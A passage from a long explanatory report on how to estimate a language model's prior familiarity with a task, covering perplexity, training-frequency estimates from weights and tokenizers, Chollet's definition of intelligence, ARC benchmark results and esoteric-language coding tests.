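Most people would do worse in base 9 than in base 10, so a model that fails in base 9 wasn't necessarily just reciting in base 10. The drop shows that the skill depends on familiar conditions, and the above-chance scores show that some of it carries over. The size of the drop may not apply to current models, because the tested models are from 2023 and later reasoning models such as o1-preview greatly narrowed similar gaps between common and rare versions of a task.

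### Perplexity as a sign of familiarity

An evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities can estimate how familiar a prompt is before scoring any answers. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · sum of log *p*(token | preceding tokens))

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average log-probability equals log(1/4), so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

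Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, used perplexity to explain why some wordings of the same request work better than others. They expanded a few hand-written prompts per task into many by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into another language and back. Over a wide range of tasks, prompts with lower perplexity gave better results, and those with the lowest were consistently effective. They take low perplexity as a sign that the model is familiar with the prompt's language.

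Perplexity works best for comparing wordings of one task. Between tasks, it is a poor measure of what a model knows, since a simple sentence about an obscure rule can be easier to predict than a complicated sentence about addition. Consistent with this, Yauney and colleagues found no link between the predictability of a benchmark's text and the models' scores. Perplexity could be used to compare a familiar task with its disguised version. If accuracy falls on the disguised version and its prompt has much higher perplexity, some of the fall may come from the strange wording.

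A single perplexity figure for a whole prompt also doesn't show which words were hard to predict. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares the perplexity of correct and incorrect versions of a prompt and calculates how much of the difference comes from the words that should matter. For "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", most of the difference should come from the verb. If it comes from other words, the correct version may have lower perplexity for a reason unrelated to grammar.

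### Demonstrations that follow a different rule

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found large gains from demonstrations that couldn't have shown the rule behind the test item. Researchers who use few-shot tests usually assume that demonstrations help by showing that rule.

In the main task, 16 fruits occupy the squares of a hidden four-by-four grid. The prompt lists the fruits passed on a random walk of 48 to 80 steps between neighbouring squares. It then gives six pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", where the second fruit is two squares to the right of the first. The model has to give the partner of another fruit. It can do this by reconstructing the grid from the walk, because consecutive fruits must be neighbours.

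The researchers call this prompt zero-shot, although it already contains six solved pairs. Each demonstration they added was a complete solved puzzle with its own walk and the fruits in different places, so its answers were useless for the puzzle being tested. Yet the accuracy of three Qwen3 models rose on all five grids as the number of demonstrations increased to 32. It rose even when the demonstrations came from grids of a different shape.

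Part of the gain came from a shortcut. The six pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 fruits, so only three can be the answer. A model that learns from the demonstrations never to repeat a fruit can raise its accuracy from 6 percent (one in 16) to 33 percent (one in three) without working out the grid. Shuffling the walk in the tested puzzle, which destroys most of the information about the grid, barely lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy.

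Stronger models did more than eliminate candidates. GPT-6.1 Terra, answering without written reasoning, passed 80 percent accuracy with 32 demonstrations, far above what elimination alone can achieve. Shuffling the walk also clearly reduced the accuracy of the three closed models tested. These models seem to have learned, or recalled, from the demonstrations how to use the information already in the puzzle.

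Solved examples from other situations also helped with choosing the next action on an unfamiliar website, finding a legal move in the board game Othello, and solving ARC puzzles, in which each puzzle has its own rule for changing a coloured grid. The ARC result is hard to interpret because the researchers counted correct squares instead of correct solutions. Copying the input grid would get more than half of the squares right on both versions of ARC, so a model could raise its score a lot by learning to return a grid of the right size.

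A gain over the zero-shot score can come from learning the format, a shortcut or a general approach to that type of problem, as well as from learning the particular rule. To isolate the rule, an evaluator could compare two prompts with the same number of demonstrations. The demonstrations in the first would follow the tested rule, and those in the second would follow different rules of the same type. If the task is to sort words by an invented rule, both prompts would show the layout and the kind of answer expected, but only the first would show how to sort the test words.

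## Can training frequency be estimated from a model's weights?

Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, and term counts from public text only roughly indicate how often a term occurs in that data. The weights may contain better evidence, because training on a term changes them. If researchers can link these changes to known counts in a model with a public training corpus, they might be able to estimate the counts for a model whose corpus is secret.

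In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues tried to estimate training frequency from a model's weights. Their estimator relies on a pattern inside language models called a linear relational embedding.

### One map for every capital

When a model processes a word, each layer computes a new list of numbers for it, called a hidden state. By the middle layers, the hidden state for "France" contains much of the model's stored information about France. To complete "The capital of France is", the later layers use this hidden state to produce a final one, which the model converts into "Paris".

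These layers do a complicated calculation. Yet Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations one simple formula gives nearly the same result for every subject:

object ≈ β · W · subject + b

Here "subject" is the hidden state for France and "object" is the final hidden state that leads the model to output Paris. W is a grid of numbers that determines how each number in the subject affects each number in the object, and b is a fixed list of numbers added at the end. The same W and b have to work for every country. To find W, the researchers calculate how the object changes when the subject changes slightly, and average this over eight examples. W tends to understate these changes, so they multiply it by a constant, β.

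They judge the formula by two measures. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which it gives the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer is correct. Causality tests whether the formula can be used to change the model's answer. For instance, the researchers run it backwards to find the change that should make the model name Rome as the capital of France:

change = W⁻¹ · (object for Rome − object for Paris)

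They add this change to the hidden state for France and let the model continue. Causality is the share of such edits that produce the intended answer. Both measures check only the answer's first token.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and, for 48 percent of them, found a formula that worked for most subjects. For other relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive, the formula often failed even when the model itself answered correctly.

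### The link with frequency

Merullo and colleagues suspected that frequency explained much of this difference. They studied 24 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, all of which have public training data. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text, and repeated the count at eight points in training.

The correlation of 0.82 mentioned earlier is between causality and the average number of times a relation's subject-object pairs occur together. Causality correlated less with the separate counts of subjects (0.66) and objects (0.59). It was consistently above 0.9 once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had a good formula then, so the number of co-occurrences seems to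 matter more than the stage of training.

A model can still answer accurately about a relation below the threshold. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars when given five demonstrations, although causality was only 44 percent and the average star and constellation had occurred together about 21 times. A missing linear formula is therefore evidence that a pair is rare, but not that the model will get it wrong.

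### Estimating counts for another model

The researchers used this link to estimate training frequency with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs for each fact were the probability the language model gave to the correct answer, the language model's accuracy on the prompt, and several versions of faithfulness and causality. They trained it on facts with known counts and tested it on relations it had not seen.

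An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count, so for a name that occurs 10,000 times, any estimate from 1,000 to 100,000 was correct. When the training and test facts both came from OLMo-7B, about 70 percent of the estimates for objects were correct. The average error was roughly 8-fold, compared with 67-fold for an estimator that used only probabilities and accuracy.

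The more important test was on a different model. The researchers trained the forest on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, then did the reverse, adjusting for the total amount of text each model had seen. These are the shares of estimates within a factor of ten:

| Count to estimate | Model tested | With faithfulness and causality | Only probabilities and accuracy | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
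| Object | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Object | OLMo | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject and object together | OLMo | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The method clearly helped with object counts in GPT-J, but much less in the other direction. For co-occurrences on OLMo, it was barely better than guessing the mean. Co-occurrence counts are tightly clustered, so the mean is often within a factor of ten of the true count. The high scores in the lower half of the table are therefore weak evidence that the method works.

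Estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten are also too coarse for many questions about few-shot tests. In the earlier invented example, the most common of the ten numbers was only 15 times as common as the least common, so tenfold errors could easily put them in the wrong order.

Individual errors can be much larger, as these estimates for GPT-J show:

| Subject | Object | Estimated count | True count | Error |
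|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2-fold |
| Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346-fold |
| Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.6-fold |
| Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207-fold |

The last two rows are both estimates of how often "Princess Diana" occurs in the Pile. The estimate changes 44-fold depending on which son the prompt mentions. Averaging over several subjects might help, but the geometric mean of these two estimates is still 31 times too low.

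Merullo and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about models they did not test. They also can't show that frequency causes linear formulas to form, because they did not retrain a model on data with different counts.

### Is frequency what makes a relation linear?

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link in a newer model, Olmo 3 7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence counts and 0.57 with object counts. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.82, because the study used a different set of relations, a rank correlation, and faithfulness instead of causality.

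Another measure predicted faithfulness better. The researchers gave the model prompts that did not mention the relation, such as "France is known for", and used its hidden states to measure how strongly it associated each subject with the answer. This measure had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that a relation tends to be linear when the answer is a prominent fact about the subject. Frequency may still play a role, since a fact may be prominent because the training text often repeats it.

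A formula can also score well because it has few answers to choose from. This is probably why the formula for the gender of a name, which had only two possible answers, did better than the prominence of the answer predicted. The model's answer for a person's university began with "University" in 54 of 91 cases, so a formula could score well by always producing that token. An estimator that relies on faithfulness could mistake such easy relations for frequent ones. This is one reason to prefer causality, as Merullo and colleagues do.

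### How far has training moved a token?

A simpler method estimates the training frequency of single tokens. A model stores a row of weights, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The row starts with random numbers, and training on the token changes them. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses the row's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) to estimate how often four open models were trained on certain tokens.

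The researchers studied tokens that stand for single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. They took rows that the model never used as examples of untrained rows. They estimated the frequencies of ordinary tokens from public text and used these tokens to learn how the norm changes with frequency. The method identified 13 bytes as untrained in all four models, and these are exactly the 13 that can't occur in valid text.

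Estimating how often a model saw the other bytes was harder. For bytes that form parts of rare characters, the typical estimate for Qwen3.8-27B was within a factor of 4 of the estimate from public text, and for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash the two estimates nearly matched. For Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, the norm gave estimates 50 to 60 times lower than public text did. In those models, the norm rises with frequency but falls for very common tokens, so a common token can look rare.

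Even the close matches are weaker evidence than they seem. The true counts are secret, and the researchers calibrated and checked the method on the same public text, in proportions they had to assume. The method would also help little with arithmetic in Qwen models, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so 24 has no row of its own.

### What a tokenizer's merge list reveals

The tokenizer also contains evidence about training data. Developers usually build it by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and merges the most common adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token. It repeats this thousands of times and records the merges in an ordered list. Companies often publish this list even for closed models, because customers need it to estimate their costs.

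Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the order of the merges to work out what kinds of text the tokenizer was trained on. Suppose the text is a mixture of English and code, with these invented pair counts:

| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| t, h | 30 | 5 |
| semicolon, new line | 1 | 20 |
| i, n | 20 | 8 |

Let α be the share of English. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, that pair must have been at least as common as a semicolon and new line:

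30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 1α + 20(1 − α)

So α, the share of English, is at least 34 percent. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon and new line next, ahead of "in", then α is at most 39 percent, and two merges have narrowed it to a range of five percentage points.

Real lists give thousands of such inequalities. Because the researchers have only samples of each kind of text, some inequalities may conflict, so the researchers search for the mixture that violates them least. In tests with known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For five kinds of English text, which share most of their vocabulary, it was about 1.3 points. The samples also have to resemble the original text. With ten languages, using Wikipedia samples for a tokenizer trained on web pages raised the typical error from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

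Hayase and colleagues estimate that 63 percent of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, which GPT-4 also uses, was code. They estimate that 3 percent of that text was in languages other than English, compared with 39 percent of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer.

But a tokenizer's training text can differ from the model's. Books make up an estimated 23 percent of the training text for Meta's first Llama tokenizer, whereas Meta reported 4.5 percent for the model's own training data. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, and those merges provide no evidence about Meta's data.

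Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) later estimated the frequency of single tokens from their position in the vocabulary, the proxy that Niu and colleagues used. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, they learned the relationship between position and frequency from public text and applied it to other tokenizers. They report an average relative error of 5.7 percent on the tokenizer of SmolLM, a model with public training data. Copying the frequency found at the same position in a public corpus gave errors of 8 to 11 percent. However, their estimate depends only on position, so two neighbouring tokens get almost the same estimate even if one is much more common.

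### Why counting terms doesn't measure a skill

All these methods estimate a model's exposure to names, tokens or broad kinds of text. Results on a few-shot reasoning test also depend on how much the model was trained on the procedure being tested, and even an exact count of "24" in the training data wouldn't show how often that number was multiplied.

Merullo and colleagues' results already showed a weaker link with frequency for commonsense relations than for facts, with a correlation of 0.42 between co-occurrence and causality across eight such relations. One pair was "researching history" and "historian", and a model can learn what historians do from plenty of text where those two terms never appear together.

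Translation is another skill that word counts predict poorly. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) examines when during training a model first translates each word correctly. The word's frequency, its translation's frequency and how often the two occurred close together explained only 8.7 percent of the variation in this timing.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for concepts used to judge writing and proofs. The study tested whether models of different sizes could apply a concept given only its name. "Active voice" consists of very common words, but applying it required a larger model than the name's frequency predicted. Some concepts that describe a compact procedure, such as dividing a long proof into lemmas, required smaller models than expected. The study describes the frequency of a concept's name as a coarse proxy, because common words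 often appear in text unrelated to the concept.

Looking for whole training texts might reveal more about how many practice problems a model was trained on. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses a model's weights to select texts from a large corpus. Fine-tuning on the selected texts sometimes produces a model almost as good as the original. But the method approximates fine-tuning data, not pretraining data, and the selected texts can work well without matching the original texts or containing the same number of practice problems.

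### Reading task recognition from hidden states

Researchers can also skip estimating frequency and check whether a model recognizes the task. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, looked for the name of the task in the model's hidden states. One of their prompts paired France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, then asked what goes with Italy, without using the word "capital".

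They took the hidden state for "Berlin" at each layer and converted it into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, as the model normally does only at the last layer. They then found the rank of "capital" and calculated:

peak inverse rank = the highest value of 1/rank across all layers

At layer 17, "capital" ranked first, so the score was 1. When the researchers replaced the capitals with "bar" and "foo", the score fell to about 0.

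In Llama 2 7B, the score was 1 for capitals, the colours of objects and the sentiment of film reviews. It was close to 0 for TREC, where the model sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and for a set of messages labelled by emotion. On the first three tasks, a single demonstration helped a lot and further ones added little, as task recognition predicts, but on the other two, accuracy kept improving with more demonstrations. When Zhao and colleagues put the test item among the demonstrations with a wrong label, models often copied that label on TREC and the emotion task, and the largest model did so almost every time.

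The low scores are weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the tasks, because they depend on which word the researchers look for. For film reviews, "sentiment" didn't show up clearly, so the researchers counted the task as recognized when a review labelled "negative" brought up "positive". For the emotion task they looked for "emotion", but the only demonstration was labelled "others", which hardly suggests emotions.

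Another possible explanation for the benefit of extra demonstrations is that they revealed more of the label names. TREC has six labels, and a prompt with one demonstration and no instructions shows only one of them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so the model had to guess the names of the other five.

Even a reliable recognition score would measure only part of a model's prior knowledge, because a model can recognize a task and still do it badly. GPT-J, for example, presumably recognized multiplication but did it badly.

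## Why test models on tasks they do not already know?

Every way of estimating a model's prior knowledge has a large margin of error, so some researchers look for tasks that models should know little about. The best-known argument for doing this comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then at Google. Chollet argued that developers can give a system skill at a task either by building in knowledge of it or by allowing unlimited practice. A high score then reflects how much knowledge and practice went in, but not how well the system would learn something else.

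Skill at chess is evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn other difficult things too. A chess program can beat that person without being able to learn anything else. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind its moves to its programmers.

### Chollet's definition

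Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, relative to what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience))

The full formula also averages over the different courses of practice that would bring a system to a set level of skill.

Several of the terms depend on algorithmic complexity. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x from input y. S is the shortest program that does the task well enough.

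| Term | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Chosen by the evaluator | How much the task matters |
| Skill | The required score on the test | How well the system must do the task |
| Priors | (H(S) − H(S given the system at the start)) / H(S) | The share of the solution that the system already contains |
| Experience | Sum over practice steps of (H(S given the system) − H(S given the system and the new data)) / H(S) | The relevant information in the practice that is new to the system |
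| Generalization difficulty | H(S given the system at the start and the shortest program that is perfect on the practice items) / H(S) | The share of the solution that neither the system nor the practice items' simplest solution supplies |

In an invented example, the shortest solution is 100 bits long and three models all reach the required skill. Setting value and skill to 1 gives these results:

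| Model | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which knew most of the solution | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| B, which knew little of it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| C, which knew little and learned slowly | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

An ordinary test would give all three models the same score. Priors and experience add up to 1 for both A and B, but B's rating is four times as high because A already had most of the information that the practice left out. C's experience exceeds 1 because information that a system does not absorb counts again the next time it appears.

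For a real model, an evaluator can measure skill and choose the value, but can't compute the other three terms because they all depend on H, which no program can compute for every input. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but priors depend on the difference between two complexities, so an estimate from two upper limits could be too high or too low. Nobody knows the shortest program for a task like judging film reviews, let alone how much of that program a model's billions of weights already contain.

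Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He suggests instead comparing only systems with similar priors, listing the priors a test assumes, limiting practice, and using tasks that neither the systems nor their developers have seen.

### A new rule for every puzzle

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, applies these ideas to 1,000 puzzles. The original release had 400 puzzles for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that stayed private. Each puzzle has an average of 3.3 demonstrations. A demonstration is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output, each up to 30 squares on a side. The solver then gets a new input and has three attempts to produce the exact output, including its size.

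In one puzzle, each input grid contains a red object and a blue object. In the output, the red object has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The puzzle has no written instructions, so the solver has to notice that neighbouring squares form objects, that only the red object moves, and that it stops on contact. Another puzzle requires counting the objects and picking the one that appears most often.

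The puzzles assume only basic notions of objects, goals, numbers up to about 10, and geometry such as symmetry and rotation. Chollet meant these to be close to the knowledge people are born with. Each puzzle has its own rule, unlike addition problems, so solving one puzzle shouldn't reveal the rule for the next.

This design limits a solver's experience to a few demonstrations and its priors to a short list, without requiring anyone to calculate either. But it works only if the solver hasn't already practised on many similar puzzles.

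### Did the puzzles stay unfamiliar?

The 800 public puzzles served as practice material, and researchers soon made more. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) uses re-arc, a set of programs that generate new examples of the training puzzles, to give a model the priors ARC assumes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that many ARC systems rely on heavy data augmentation (altered copies of the puzzles) or on priors their designers built in.

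Two small networks give a rough idea of how much a network can learn from the public puzzles. CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC. Vakde's network, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, also started from random weights but trained on all the public puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and solved 44 percent. The two networks differ in design, so training on more puzzles may not explain the whole difference, but Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

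Large language models seem to know the puzzles too. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the tests, found a sign of this while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses to display those numbers. A model that matched ten colours to ten digits at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

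ARC Prize concludes that ARC data is well represented in Gemini. This is good evidence that Gemini recognized the type of puzzle, but not that it had seen the hidden puzzles or their answers. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether developers trained on such data deliberately, or exactly how much the data helps. Keeping test puzzles private prevents models from memorizing them, but a model can still benefit from practicing on public puzzles that are similar enough. The paper introducing *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives this problem as a reason for changing the format.

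### Scores in late 2026

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. At each step, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. In 2019, Chollet had suggested a more interactive test, in which solvers could keep requesting new examples and their score would depend on how much feedback they needed.

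ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the number of actions a model takes. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as a baseline taken from people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two setups for testing models. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses long histories.

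The December 2026 results for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from a news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). For ARC-AGI-1, *PotARCin* (2026) describes scores as nearly saturated, and *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gives the human average.

| Test | Best result in late 2026 | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Close to the maximum | 64 percent on average, on the public evaluation puzzles |
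| ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25 percent on the private puzzles (Yi-Chia Chen's system) | People can solve the puzzles without training |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 81.2 percent (Claude Fable 5.2) | People can solve every game |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | 100 percent (GPT-6.2 Astra) | People can solve every game |

Scores rose quickly. A year earlier, the winning competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 had scored 24 percent at $0.20 per puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 percent at $2.20. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54 percent at about $30 per puzzle, using extra software that had it check and revise its answers. On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score rose from 0.51 percent in March 2026 to 7.78 percent in July.

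According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapter by September. The whole test cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and about $19,000 with the adapter. More reasoning made the standard test cheaper because the model finished the games in fewer actions. With medium reasoning effort, the model scored only 38.6 percent and the test cost about $48,000.

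A high score on hidden puzzles or games is good evidence that a model can work out rules it hasn't seen before, but weaker evidence that it could do so without practice on similar material. *PotARCin* questions whether solving an ARC puzzle even means the model has learned a rule it could apply to closely related problems.

### Why discount what a model knows?

One objection to Chollet's approach is that prior knowledge is part of real ability. In the example above, model A knew the most about the task and got the lowest rating. Knowledge also helps people learn. A doctor can understand a new disease faster than a layperson by comparing it with diseases the doctor already knows, and it would be odd to call the doctor a worse learner because of that knowledge.

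The same seems true of language models. ARC Prize observed in 2025 that their reasoning performance depended on how much they knew about a subject. By December 2026, Faisal reports, the organisers were citing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The model knew a great deal of mathematics, but no training text could have contained the solution.

Chollet accepts the objection when the only goal is to do a particular task, but not when developers want a system to handle tasks they didn't prepare it for. The proof weakens the practical argument for separating the two, because it shows that a model can use its knowledge to go well beyond known results. But it doesn't show how well a model would learn from a few examples in an area its training barely covered.

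Another worry is that ARC is too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet listed a similar weakness in 2019, when nobody had shown that ARC scores predicted performance on anything else. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that intelligence is only efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one sign of it. A claim that a model learned particular rules from particular demonstrations doesn't require a stronger link to intelligence.

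### Can any test do without priors?

No task is free of priors, because demonstrations alone never determine a rule. The demonstrations with the red and blue objects also fit the rule "move until the objects touch, unless the grid is 17 squares wide", if no grid is that wide. To reject that rule, a solver has to already favour simpler ones, and this preference is a prior. A language model's training data also includes text about shapes, collisions and board games, so even a new puzzle will have familiar parts.

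A comparison can be fair even when priors aren't zero, as long as they are similar or researchers can inspect them. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver that has no neural network. Its knowledge of objects and patterns is written directly into the code, where anyone can read it. It solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Nobody can write out a language model's knowledge this way, so although ARC lists the priors that should be enough to solve its puzzles, researchers can't tell from that list what knowledge a language model used.

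People also bring prior knowledge to these tasks. Adults have spent years watching objects move and collide, and many have played puzzle games. They also see an ARC grid as a coloured picture, whereas a language model usually gets it as text. ARC's designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so the gap between people and models may partly reflect how well the tasks suit human experience. Chollet admits that scientists don't know exactly what knowledge is innate, or whether ARC captures it correctly.

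This makes human scores a poor measure of how efficiently models learn. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3 levels. It played efficiently, but it may have known more about such games beforehand. Human scores are better for checking that the puzzles are solvable. If people can solve a puzzle without training, its demonstrations must contain enough information for someone with ordinary human knowledge, so a model's failure can't be due to an unsolvable puzzle.

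### Hard or just unfamiliar?

An unfamiliar task can also be hard for other reasons, such as a large grid, a long search or a need to remember many moves. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that language models scored over 90 percent in many MMLU subjects but below 20 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and concludes that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. But ARC-AGI-2 could also have been harder for reasons unrelated to novelty.

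A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can be very misleading. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored under 1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize examined 160 of their runs and found three recurring types of error. That July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it kept its earlier reasoning and the software condensed long histories. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

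Zeng, Wang and colleagues produced an even larger improvement with software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 to 95.35 percent with no change to its weights. The researchers reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which inflates the final score somewhat. The software also gives the model a strategy, which would be a prior under Chollet's definition. Because the games were public, developers could also adapt their software to them. One competitor mentioned by ARC Prize (2026) found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

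Even with these reservations, the earlier score can't have meant that the model was unable to work out the rules. To tell unfamiliarity from other kinds of difficulty, an evaluator needs a familiar task that is otherwise just as hard.

### What a test needs to support a claim about learning

Whether the task is a grid puzzle, an obscure programming language or an invented rulebook, the evaluator first needs evidence that the model has little prior knowledge of it. Good evidence would be that the task type itself, not just the set of items, was created after the model's training ended, and that the model scores low when the demonstrations follow other rules of the same type. The evaluator should also check the model's reasoning for knowledge that the prompt didn't supply, such as the ARC colours in Gemini's reasoning.

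The test also needs a comparison task that is equally difficult but that the model already knows. For ARC, an evaluator could keep the puzzles the same and replace the usual digits with arbitrary symbols. If a model solved 90 percent of the puzzles with digits and 60 percent with symbols, familiarity with the format would likely explain the difference. If it solved 62 percent with digits and 60 percent with symbols, most of its failures would have some other cause.

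As with the disguised linguistics puzzles, the new symbols must not make the task itself harder. Testing people only partly checks this, so an evaluator could also train a small network from scratch on each version. The version with new symbols also tests only familiarity with ARC's format. Measuring the benefit of knowing the rules would require a second set of puzzles whose rules are equally complex but less familiar.

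The demonstrations must contain enough information to identify the rule. Suppose 1,000 rules are equally plausible at first, and each demonstration eliminates half of the remaining wrong ones. After four demonstrations, about 62 wrong rules would still fit, so even a perfect learner would probably choose a wrong one. After 14, usually no wrong rules would remain. A model that fails with four demonstrations and succeeds with 14 may therefore be learning as fast as possible.

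Finally, the evaluator needs to know what score a good learner would get from the same prompt. For puzzles like ARC, that score has to come from people who haven't practised, and they should see the material in a form as close as possible to what the model sees. For artificial tasks, researchers can often calculate the best possible score, as they did with ridge regression for hidden lists of weights. A model that scores 60 percent has learned most of what it could from the demonstrations if a perfect learner would score 65, but has missed much of it if a perfect learner would score 100.

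## How well do models learn unfamiliar languages and rules from a prompt?

Programming languages are a convenient test of how well a model learns something new, because a short manual can define one completely and a computer can check every answer. If a model can solve a problem in Python but not in a language it barely knows, the problem isn't too hard for it. The model may lack practice with the language, or the language may be awkward to use. The languages that researchers have tested most thoroughly are both rare and awkward, so it's hard to tell which of these causes the failures.

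### Five strange programming languages

People invent esoteric programming languages as jokes or challenges, not for practical work. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, each solvable in any of five such languages. They range from adding two numbers to working out who survives when people in a circle drop out one by one. A program must pass all six of a problem's tests to count as solving it.

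Each of the five models tested received documentation for the language in every prompt. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but in the esoteric languages no model solved any problem outside the 20 easiest.

| Language | How it works | GitHub repositories | Best score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | An ordinary, widely used language | 684,596 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers on a long tape of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2 |
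| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and the program can move across it in four directions | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, only functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | The program is a play, and the characters' lines do the arithmetic | 11 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 got the top score of 11.2 percent by solving 9 of the 80 problems. It revised its programs up to five times, after seeing the test inputs, the expected outputs and what its program had produced. When models had only one try, the highest score was 7 of 80.

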